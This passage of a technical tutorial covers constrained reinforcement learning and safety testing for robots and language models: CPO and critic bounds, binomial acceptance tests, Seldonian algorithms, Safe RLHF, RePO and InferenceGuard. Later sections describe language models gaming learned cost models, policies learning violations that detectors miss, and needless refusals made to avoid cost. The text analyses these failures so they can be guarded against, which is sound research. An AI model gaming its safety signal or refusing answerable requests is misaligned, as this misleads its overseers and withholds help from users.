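The designer can start from a safe policy, because its cost value function satisfies the second condition exactly. If that policy doesn't use the whole budget, the designer can distribute the rest among the states. The agent may then change its policy by any amount without CPO's step-size error, provided that the new policy still meets both conditions.

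The guarantee applies to expected cost, and it requires the program to know the costs and transition probabilities. If the true probability of reaching the garden were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the second policy would have an expected cost of 0.1, twice the budget. When there are too many states to list, a program that uses a neural network also can't check every one. According to Efroni and colleagues, some of these algorithms are approximately safe during learning, but it is hard to analyse whether and how fast they converge.

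### When the guarantee depends on a learned critic

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* has a theorem about the probability of failure after each update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) × γ × A_max / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the chosen limit, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The last term comes from CPO. The new policy may exceed the limit because of sampling error and the size of the update, but the critic's overestimate offsets some of this.

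With the same numbers as before, the last term is again 1,400, but the quantity on the left now cannot exceed 1. Δ would have to be 14 to offset this term, and a critic that inaccurate would be useless for identifying dangerous actions. The proof also combines an undiscounted failure probability with a term from a theorem about discounted cost, so it may not fully account for late failures.

The theorem also requires a very strict filter. The threshold for a single action is (1 − γ) times χ minus the failure rate in the previous round, with the subtraction done first. If γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and the previous failure rate was 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. A neural network's errors can easily exceed this. In practice, the program draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest forecast.

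A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t as training proceeds, the total after T steps grows at most in proportion to √(S × A × T), where A is the number of actions. As the limit approaches zero, meeting it requires a policy that never fails, such as the courier's long way. The bound grows with the number of states, so it is useless when the states are continuous.

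The researchers acknowledge that their theorems cannot account precisely for the errors of a neural network early in training.

### When the guarantee depends on a learned model

Shmueli and Shperberg ask how much the real cost of a policy can differ from the cost that a world model predicts. Their theorem uses two average errors, measured in the situations that the policy visits in the real environment:

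- ε_c limits the average error in the predicted cost of a step
- ε_P limits the average error in the predicted probabilities of what happens next.

If costs span a range of c_max and the model looks H steps ahead, the real and predicted discounted costs differ by at most

margin = ε_c × (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) + c_max × ε_P × (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1))

If a policy's predicted cost is below the budget by at least this margin, its actual cost over those H steps is also within the budget. The second sum is larger because an early mistake about where the agent goes affects every later cost.

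With γ = 0.99 and H = 14, the values Shmueli and Shperberg used in their experiments, the margin is 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_maxε_P. Costs over 14 steps cannot differ by more than 13.1c_max, so the theorem gives no information once ε_P exceeds 0.16. On a simulated running robot, they estimated that ε_c was at most 0.004, which adds only about 0.05 to the margin. The only upper bound on ε_P they could calculate from recorded data was above 1, which doesn't help because ε_P can never exceed 1. They conclude that the theorem is uninformative for their tasks.

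The margin grows with the horizon. Without a fixed horizon, it becomes ε_c/(1 − γ) + γc_maxε_P/(1 − γ)², which is 100ε_c + 9,900c_maxε_P at γ = 0.99. CPO's bound has the same 1/(1 − γ)² factor.

The theorem applies to neural networks because it makes no assumption about how the model works. It bounds expected cost only for a fixed policy. When training changes the policy, the agent visits different states, so both errors must be measured again.

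A violation that the model fails to predict increases ε_c. In the two-action example, ε_c is at least 1, so the theorem still holds, but its margin is too large to certify that the policy meets a budget of 0.

A designer may not know the true ε_c. For the model that always predicts 0 although a violation occurs once in 1,000 steps, the true ε_c is 0.001. This adds 0.013 to the margin, which exactly covers the missing cost. But if the designer checks the model against 500 real steps, there is a 61% chance that they contain no violation. The designer would then measure an error of 0 and might certify a policy that is over its budget.

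## Testing the violation rate of a trained policy

Theorems about training depend on how the policy learned. Someone who has to approve a finished policy can instead run it and count the violations. This works even if a supplier keeps the policy's internals secret, which is the situation *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers.

### Counting violations in fresh episodes

The test has five steps:

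1. The tester freezes the policy, together with any filter or backup controller that will run alongside it.
2. The tester decides in advance on the tolerated violation probability δ, the confidence level and the number of episodes, n.
3. The policy runs in n new episodes, drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use it.
4. The tester counts the episodes with at least one violation, k.
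5. The tester calculates an upper limit on the violation rate and accepts the policy only if this limit is at most δ.

The upper limit comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count in n independent episodes. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate p at which a count of k or lower would have a probability of exactly 0.05:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

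Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. The result is the Clopper–Pearson limit. If a policy's true rate is above δ, the test accepts it at most 5% of the time. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this limit is valid for any number of episodes, unlike limits based on the normal distribution. After ten episodes without a violation, the simplest normal-based method would give an upper limit of 0.

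If there are no violations, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The number of violation-free episodes needed is therefore

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ)

rounded up. This gives 59 episodes for a rate of 0.05 and 2,995 for a rate of 0.001. For small rates, the answer is close to 3/δ.

A test that allows no violations also rejects many acceptable policies. A courier that always takes the pavement has a true rate of 0.02, well below 0.05, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trips without a violation. The tester can allow a few violations and run more trips:

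| Trips with a violation allowed | Trips needed | Chance that the pavement courier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

All four tests give the same protection against a bad policy, provided the tester picks one beforehand. If a supplier may repeat the 59-trip test up to ten times, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.05 has a 39% chance of passing at least once.

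The episodes must also represent the conditions of use. If the courier will work in four neighbourhoods, a test on mixed trips gives a bound only on the average violation rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05 in every neighbourhood, the tester needs 86 violation-free trips in each, because each of the four tests must meet a stricter confidence level.

GS and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they tested 12 policies for simulated robots at nine levels of noise, with 10,000 episodes per setting. They wanted the upper limits on the failure rate at all nine levels to hold together with 90% confidence. An episode was a failure if the robot did not complete its task or had a total cost above 100, and the upper limit had to be at most 5%. One policy for steering a car failed in 4.60% of noise-free episodes, but did not pass because its upper limit was 5.10%.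 It would have passed with a 90% limit for the noise-free setting alone, which would have been about 4.9%.

Counting missed tasks as failures prevents a robot from passing the test by giving up immediately, but the resulting failure rate combines missed tasks with violations. The same car policy exceeded the cost limit in 3.00% of episodes and missed its task in 1.64%. A tester concerned with rights should report the two rates separately.

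A budget on average cost needs a different upper limit, because costs can take many values. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the cost of an episode. At 95% confidence it adds

range × √( ln 20 / 2n )

to the measured average. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 100, 10,000 episodes still leave a margin of 1.2. GS and colleagues used the inequality for rewards, where the possible range was very wide. For a policy with an average reward of 26.45, it guaranteed only that the true average was above −273.54.

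### How much driving shows that a vehicle is safe

Confirming a very low violation rate requires a very long test. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite 36,868 road deaths in the United States in 2018 and 273,602,100 registered vehicles, which is about 1.3 deaths per 10,000 vehicles per year. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle has a lower rate, a tester would need about 22,000 vehicle-years without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles about 22 years. If one death occurred, the tester would need about 35,000 vehicle-years.

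Even a vehicle twice as safe as the average would have only a 22% chance of completing 22,000 vehicle-years without a death. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope for rates orders of magnitude lower, and showing a rate ten times lower would take ten times as many vehicle-years. Strictly speaking, testers must also restart the count whenever the manufacturer changes the policy. They therefore have to use simulators or count more frequent events, such as near misses, and show that the results predict deaths.

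### Learning algorithms with a built-in safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The journal *Science* published a later version of the work in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

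1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is acceptable, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. This is separate from the tolerated violation rate. For example, a designer may require a violation rate below 0.001 and accept a 5% chance that the returned policy does not meet that requirement.

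The algorithm splits the data because a search favours policies that were lucky on the data used to choose them. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a policy on 50 trips each, and each version has a true violation rate of 0.05. There is an 80% chance that at least one version has no violations in its 50 trips. Testing that version on fresh data would reveal that it is no better than the others.

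Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule for how much insulin a patient injects before a meal, and was not supposed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials it never returned a rule that did so, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized it.

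In this experiment, the new rule only had to be no worse than the old one. The algorithm chose from a short list of candidates, so it tested each one on all the data at a stricter confidence level instead of splitting the data. It calculated its limits with Student's t-test, which is only approximate for data that are not normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" and prefer them in practice because exact limits often require too much data.

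Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and none of the 30 models they trained in one experiment was unsafe. By the binomial formula, this shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

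If no candidate policy passes, *SNPL* (2025), a method for choosing policies from recorded data, returns the policy already in use. This is reasonable only if that policy is acceptable.

### Estimating violations from logged data

When a test run could hurt people, the tester can estimate a new policy's violation rate from records of an older one. The standard method is importance sampling, which gives each recorded episode a weight:

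weight = probability of its actions under the new policy / probability under the old policy

The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of all episodes with a violation, divided by the total number of episodes.

Suppose the old courier policy crossed the garden on 40% of trips and took the pavement on 60%. In a typical log of 1,000 trips, 80 garden trips and 12 pavement trips end in a violation. The new policy crosses the garden on one trip in six, so the weight is (1/6)/0.4 = 0.42 for a garden trip and (5/6)/0.6 = 1.39 for a pavement trip. The estimate is

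(80 × 0.42 + 12 × 1.39) / 1,000 = 0.05

which is the new policy's true rate. But Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.10, so 1,000 logged trips would not be enough to show that the policy meets a limit of 0.05.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the two policies differ greatly. If the old policy had crossed the garden on only 1% of trips, each violation there would have a weight of 16.7, and one violation more or fewer would change the estimate by 0.017. If it had never crossed the garden, the log would contain no evidence about the garden. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

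In longer episodes, the weights of the decisions multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 1.39 each give an episode a weight of about 27, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. In the insulin study, Thomas and colleagues avoided this by drawing a complete treatment rule at random for each day, so each day had only one weight.

A log with no violations is also a problem for approximate methods. Every weighted value is 0, so a t-test gives an upper limit of 0 on the violation rate, however short the log is.

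*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) splits the logged data into two parts, one for training a policy and one for checking it. If the policy fails the check, the method trains another that stays closer to the old policy. Each further check on the same data weakens the guarantee, because an unsafe policy gets another chance to pass by luck. For the same reason, a supplier should not be able to repeat a test until the policy passes.

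A safe training log does not prove that a policy is safe, because small errors in copying the recorded episodes can take the policy into situations those episodes never reached. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) guarantee a limit on the share of unsafe episodes in the training data but say explicitly that they do not certify the policy. In their simulated swimming task with a cost budget of 20, policies trained to copy only episodes within the budget had an average cost of 37, with a 95% interval of ±31 over five training seeds.

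### Comparing the critic's forecasts with what happened

If the agent uses a cost critic to choose or veto actions, the tester should check the critic as well. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) states that underestimated costs often lead to unsafe policies. A critic that predicts the probability of a violation is calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies. For example, violations should follow 5% of the actions for which it predicts a probability of 0.05.

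To test whether the critic's forecasts are calibrated, the tester records one forecast per episode, for example at the first decision, and groups episodes with similar forecasts. The share of episodes with a violation in each group should match the group's average forecast. Suppose a group of 300 episodes has an average forecast of 0.01. If the critic is calibrated, the tester should see about three episodes with violations, and would see eight or more only about 1% of the time. Eight would therefore be strong evidence that the critic's forecasts are too low.

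A test that compares the critic's predictions with observed costs must use the same quantity for both. If the critic discounts future costs, the tester has to discount the observed costs too, or the critic will appear to underestimate them even when its predictions are correct.

The check should also cover the actions the finished policy chooses, because a veto allows some actions whose forecasts are mistakenly low. The groups just below the veto's threshold need the most episodes, because errors there change which actions the agent may take.

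Calibration alone does not make a critic useful. If 5% of all trips end in a violation, a critic that always forecasts 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but gives the same forecast for the garden and the pavement. The tester should also measure how many violations followed a high forecast.

One possible correction is to train several critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the average of their forecasts plus k times the standard deviation, where k sets the degree of caution. The grouped comparison can show whether k is large enough. But if all the critics make the same mistake, the standard deviation is small and the correction hardly helps.

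### Training seeds, budgets and checkpoints

A binomial test covers one frozen policy. Showing that a training method produces safe policies requires several training runs with different random seeds, each counted as a single trial. If five out of five runs produce an acceptable policy, the method's true failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, the limit is 26%. Running more test episodes per policy does not lower these limits.

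Results vary between training runs with different seeds. In one setting that Spoor and colleagues tested, the average cost over ten seeds was 23.4, within the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 6.6, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per method and task. They trained a PPO-Lagrangian policy for a four-legged robot with an average cost limit of 25, but its cost exceeded 100 in 79.7% of test episodes. With one seed, we cannot tell whether the method is unsuitable for the task or this run went badly.

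Researchers should also test several cost limits, since the best method at one limit may not be the best at another. A designer who has already chosen a policy and a cost limit does not need this comparison.

Training programs often save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and designers pick the best one. This is fine if the chosen checkpoint then passes a test on new episodes. Reports on a training method should also give the result for the final policy, which shows whether training ends with a safe policy or only produces one along the way.

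### Correcting for detector errors

The tester may rely on a program or a person to detect violations, and either can make mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that contain a real violation, and recall is the share of episodes with a violation that the detector flags. The corrected count is

flags × precision / recall

Suppose a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 flags 12 of 1,000 episodes. About 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 of the flags are correct. These are 80% of all episodes with a violation, so the true number of such episodes is about 10.8 / 0.8 = 13.5. Correcting for the detector's errors therefore raises the estimated violation rate from 1.2% to 1.35%.

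A detector's precision depends on how common violations are, so a figure from its development may not apply to the test. If its precision was 0.9 on development episodes, 10% of which contained violations, it would be only 0.45 on test episodes if 1% of them contained violations, because false alarms would make up more of the flags. Having people review the flagged episodes solves this problem, and is easy when there are only 12.

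Recall is harder to measure. In the example, the other 988 episodes contain only about 2.7 missed violations, so a random sample of 100 would usually include none. The tester can instead stage violations and see how many the detector flags, although staged violations may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Missed violations also lengthen the test. If the detector has a 0.8 probability of flagging an episode that contains a violation, and the true violation rate is 0.05, it correctly flags only 4% of episodes. The tester then needs 74 episodes without a flag instead of 59.

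The test should use a different detector from the one used in training. Otherwise the policy may have learned to commit violations that the detector misses, which would lower the detector's recall from what it was before training. Chittepu and colleagues use the same learned cost model for training and for their safety test, so the test's guarantee applies to that model's scores and not directly to harm.

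### Changed conditions and unmeasured harms

All these limits assume that future episodes come from the same conditions as the test. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption for their language models and note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The courier's conditions could change when a new school opens or snow covers the edge of a lawn.

GS and colleagues' most reliable policy on a navigation task failed in 2.87% of episodes without noise and 2.96% with random noise in its actions. When they also added noise to its observations, it failed in 68.15%. Two policies trained without a cost limit had higher failure rates without noise but lower ones under both kinds of noise (37.9% and 47.9%), so the ranking without noise was a poor guide to the ranking with it.

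Some of these failures were missed tasks, but noise can also increase violations. For one of the car policies, the share of episodes over the cost limit rose from 3.7% to 20.2% under the same combination of noise. Testing several kinds and levels of noise can show where a policy stops being reliable, but only for the changes the tester thought to include.

The count also leaves out any harm that the cost signal omits, such as injuries to pets if the courier's signal covers only trespass.

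## Cost models and cost critics in language model training

A language model is a policy too. Each token it writes, a word or part of a word, is an action. The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and one reply is one episode. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes language model safety in these terms, with a cost value function for each constraint. The environment adds no randomness, because the next state is the old text plus the new token.

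The main difference from the courier robot is the cost signal. Harmful text can't be marked on a map, so researchers train a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a finished reply is. A second network, the cost critic, forecasts this score while the reply is unfinished. Suppose someone asks about cleaning products, and the critic's forecast rises from −4 to 3 when the language model writes "To make the gas, mix". Training then makes these words less likely, even though the cost model scores only the finished reply.

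### Separate labels, models and critics

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference learning. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and the language model learns to write replies with high predicted scores. If people make only one comparison per pair, they have to decide for themselves how much harm a helpful answer is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgements instead:

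1. Annotators check each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and discrimination. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. They rank replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. The language model writes replies, and the two models score them.
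5. A reward critic and a cost critic turn these scores into advantages for each token, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the language model.
6. The program adjusts λ according to the recent average cost.

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

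The cost model has to fit both kinds of harmlessness data. For a score C, it assumes

P(reply 1 is more harmful than reply 2) = σ( C₁ − C₂ )

P(a reply is harmful) = σ( C )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The rankings determine only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well. The safety labels fix the zero point, because a score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm. A score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −3 means about 5%.

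Training also penalises the language model for drifting from its starting version. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty into the reward and half into the cost. They normalise the weights on reward and cost as Spoor and colleagues do, so the penalty's total influence is the same at every λ.

The researchers went through the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they attacked the latest model to find prompts that still led to harmful replies, and added these to the training data. The share of replies to test prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful than Alpaca-7B.

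These figures reflect the whole procedure, including the new data. To test the multiplier on its own, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved results on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjusted multiplier, as judged by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They did not test any weight between 2 and 5, so a fixed weight in that range might have done as well.

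### Harmless replies can pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most 0. They could not guarantee this for every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

A limit on the average cost is weaker here than it was for the courier. The courier's cost is never negative, so a limit on its expected cost also limits the violation rate. But a cost model gives negative scores to harmless replies, and these can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. The table compares two language models on four prompts.

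| Prompt | Cost of model A's reply | Cost of model B's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | −12 | −4 |
| Planning a holiday | −8 | −3 |
| Reading a partner's private messages | 2 | −2 |
| Building a weapon | 6 | −1 |
| **Average cost** | −3 | −2.5 |
| **Average of max(0, cost)** | 2 | 0 |
| **Average probability of harm, σ(cost)** | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Model A meets a limit of −3 with two probably harmful replies out of four, while Model B exceeds it even though all four of its replies are probably harmless. Model A could give worse weapon instructions and still meet the limit if its soup recipe became more innocuous.

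Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with max(0, cost), so a harmless reply counts as 0 however negative its cost. The average can then be 0 only if no reply has a positive cost. In each round, RePO trains on reward alone for replies whose cost is 0 or below, and on reward minus λ times cost for the rest. For model A, only the last two replies would incur a penalty.

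The weight λ in RePO can only rise, up to a maximum that the designer sets. An ordinary multiplier falls when the agent's cost is below its budget, but RePO's budget is 0 and the average of max(0, cost) can never be negative. The theory of duality gaps doesn't apply either, because it requires a policy with an expected cost strictly below the budget.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Meta's smaller Llama3.2-3B. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for one goal and then for the other. They used the cost model to evaluate replies to test prompts from the Safe RLHF data and GPT-4 to evaluate replies to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns of the table are not directly comparable.

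| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
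| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models, according to both judges. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, far below any limit used in its training, but more than 9% of its replies had a positive cost. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained all three methods themselves, while for Alpaca they used models that other teams had released.

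RePO's limit on each reply gives the model no incentive to lower a score below 0, so it leaves less margin for errors in the cost model than an average limit of −3 does. Even so, RePO's average costs in these tests were below −12.

### High confidence in the average

Chittepu and colleagues, whose safety test for language models came up in the previous section, also make the training constraint stricter so that the model is more likely to pass:

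average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

The margin K shrinks as the number of sampled replies grows. It allows for sampling error and for the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates.

This deals with uncertainty about the average, but harmless replies can still offset harmful ones. If model A's four costs were typical of 4,000 test prompts, the standard deviation would be about 7.3 and the upper bound on the average cost, at 90% confidence, would be −2.85. The model would pass a test with a limit of 0, even though half of its replies are harmful.

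Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. The rankings don't tie a score of 0 to the boundary between safe and harmful, so it is unclear what passing the test at 0 means.

They compared their method with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the Llama3.2-3B trained with their method more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the model more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, but a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the two were equally harmless. They also tried five limits between 0 and −12, with one run each. Their method met all five, but Safe RLHF did not meet the two strictest.

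A later method by the same group, RAD (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

### Training without critics

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Safe RLHF also trains two critics. Several newer methods do not use critics.

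Chittepu and colleagues generate two replies to each prompt and use the score of one as the baseline for the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares replies to the same prompt, but in larger groups. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the reply has the same advantage, so the advantage does not show which words made the reply harmful.

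With two signals, the result depends on whether the program divides by the standard deviation before or after combining them. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) calculates a separate advantage for the reward and for each constraint, then combines the advantages. The table shows why this helps, using a group of four replies with λ = 1.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised separately |
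|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 10 | 0 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Unhelpful and harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Helpful and harmful | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 | 1 | −1.09 | −2 |

If the program combines the signals before normalising them, the large differences in reward outweigh the cost, and training makes the helpful but harmful reply more likely. A λ of 10 would also prevent this, but the right value would differ between groups. However, separate normalisation inflates trivial differences in cost.

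Group methods also have a problem when all replies in a group are equally harmful. Each reply then has a cost advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing about harm from that prompt, however high λ is. A critic trained on other prompts could still rate the replies as worse than average.

*Faithful GRPO* raises and lowers its multipliers during training. Its experiments test spatial reasoning about images at two model sizes, not harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also pairs GRPO with multipliers, and normalises them so that one constraint can dominate the update if necessary.

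Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. SACPO and SafeDPO (2025) adapt it to use separate judgements of helpfulness and harm.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also avoids a reward model and has the stricter aim of keeping every policy used in training within the constraint. It proves that this holds with high probability. However, in its theory, a tenfold gain in accuracy would take at least ten million times as many human judgements.

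### Steering a reply with a cost value

A cost critic can also guide a language model that has already finished training. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, do this with a method called InferenceGuard, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Their critic is a small network that reads the language model's internal state and makes two forecasts: the probability that the budget will last until the end of the reply, and the quality of the finished reply. The program then writes as follows:

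1. It draws several possible continuations, each a fixed number of tokens long, from the unchanged language model.
2. It gives a large penalty to any continuation for which the budget has a 50% chance or less of lasting.
3. It keeps the continuations with the best forecast quality and extends them in the same way.
4. When the replies are complete, it uses their measured costs instead of the forecasts.

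If every continuation fails, the program bans the tokens those continuations used at the same positions, so the next attempt must be different.

The critic learns from replies that the language model wrote without this guidance, so its cost forecasts are probably too high. But a threshold of 50% is very permissive, and the method relies on checking the reply again after every few words.

Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1 if some policy can do so and costs are never negative. In practice, the search used by their method, InferenceGuard, is only approximate. With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within the limit on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. It had the highest safety rate on both models in a comparison with four other steering methods, each of which subtracted a weighted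 cost, and with versions of two of them that tracked the budget. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to trick the model for future work.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* keeps the Lagrange multiplier but also leaves the language model unchanged, setting the trade-off between reward and cost when the model writes its reply.

### Refusing as a way to avoid cost

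The easiest way for a language model to avoid harmful replies is to refuse. The reward model discourages this because people rate refusals as unhelpful, but the cost term can outweigh the reward if its multiplier, λ, is large enough. Suppose a harmless answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of −1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −8. At λ = 1, the answer scores 4 + 1 = 5 and the refusal scores 0 + 8 = 8, so the model refuses a request it could have answered safely.

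RePO's max(0, cost) removes this incentive by setting both costs to 0, so the answer outscores the refusal 4 to 0 at any λ. Average reward rose on both models, which is consistent with fewer needless refusals but is not a direct measure of them.

A model can also say little without refusing. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the ARGS method, which picks each token by its reward and cost, kept answers safe mostly by making them very short.

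*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that read both images and text, gives refusals a budget of their own. It divides prompts into harmful and benign ones. A scorer estimates the probability that a reply gives real help with a harmful request, that it declines, and that it is useful. One multiplier penalises harmful help on harmful prompts, and another penalises refusals on benign prompts. The base reward for a benign prompt is

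0.65 × P(useful) + 0.35 × (1 − P(refusal))

A useful answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 has a base reward of 0.92. A refusal with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 has a base reward of 0.05, and the refusal multiplier widens the gap.

The labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless come from the data rather than the scorer, because models often flag innocent requests. If the scorer misclassified a programmer's question about how to kill a process as a violent request, every real answer would have a high cost, and the language model could avoid that cost only by refusing. Relying on labels in the data means that people have to sort the prompts correctly in advance.

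Because the penalties are probabilities, they cannot be negative, and a harmless reply can offset a harmful one only by lowering the average rate. The budget is a limit on the expected rate of harm, as it was for the courier.

### Exploiting the cost model

Training pushes a language model towards replies with low predicted cost, and some of these are harmful replies to which the cost model wrongly assigns a low cost. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test replies correctly as safe or harmful, and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. The ranking accuracy cannot be much higher, since annotators agreed on only about two thirds of safety judgements.

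Peng and colleagues scale down the reward and cost signals to stop the language model from producing meaningless text that scores well on both. Fluent replies with hidden harm are harder to notice than nonsense. In their Alpaca tests, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. Safe RLHF trains directly against a cost model, so this disagreement may be a sign of exploitation, but the different prompts could also explain it.

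Collecting new labels after each round helps because annotators then see replies from the latest model. Tests also need a judge that was not used in training, but many studies use the same few cost models. RePO and InferenceGuard rely on the ones Dai and colleagues released, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used one of them to train a tiny language model, Pythia-70m. If these cost models fail to detect a kind of harm, all of these methods will appear safer than they are.

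### Models that act

Dai and colleagues trained and tested their models on single replies. A model that uses tools takes many actions per task, and some of them, such as deleting a file, do harm before the task is finished. Assigning a cost to each action suits such a model better than giving one score at the end.

Constrained training already exists for robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SafeVLA as extending the CMDP approach to such models. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains them in a learned simulator, which avoids real collisions during training. It counts a run as a success only if the robot completes its task without a collision, so refusing to move counts as a failure, as in the tests by GS and colleagues. A robot that completes 80% of its tasks but hits something in a quarter of those runs would score 60%.

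### What developers have published

Several developers have scored safety separately from helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues cite work by Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind and by Mu and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI that combines the two scores directly. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) also has a separate model for each. Chittepu and colleagues describe its safety model as a constraint in one passage and as part of a heuristic combination in another. Dai and colleagues say that this approach requires setting the weights by hand.

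A separate safety score corresponds to the cost model in Safe RLHF, but a developer can use one without a cost critic, a budget or an adjusted multiplier. These publications are also two to four years old, so they are weak evidence of how developers train current models.
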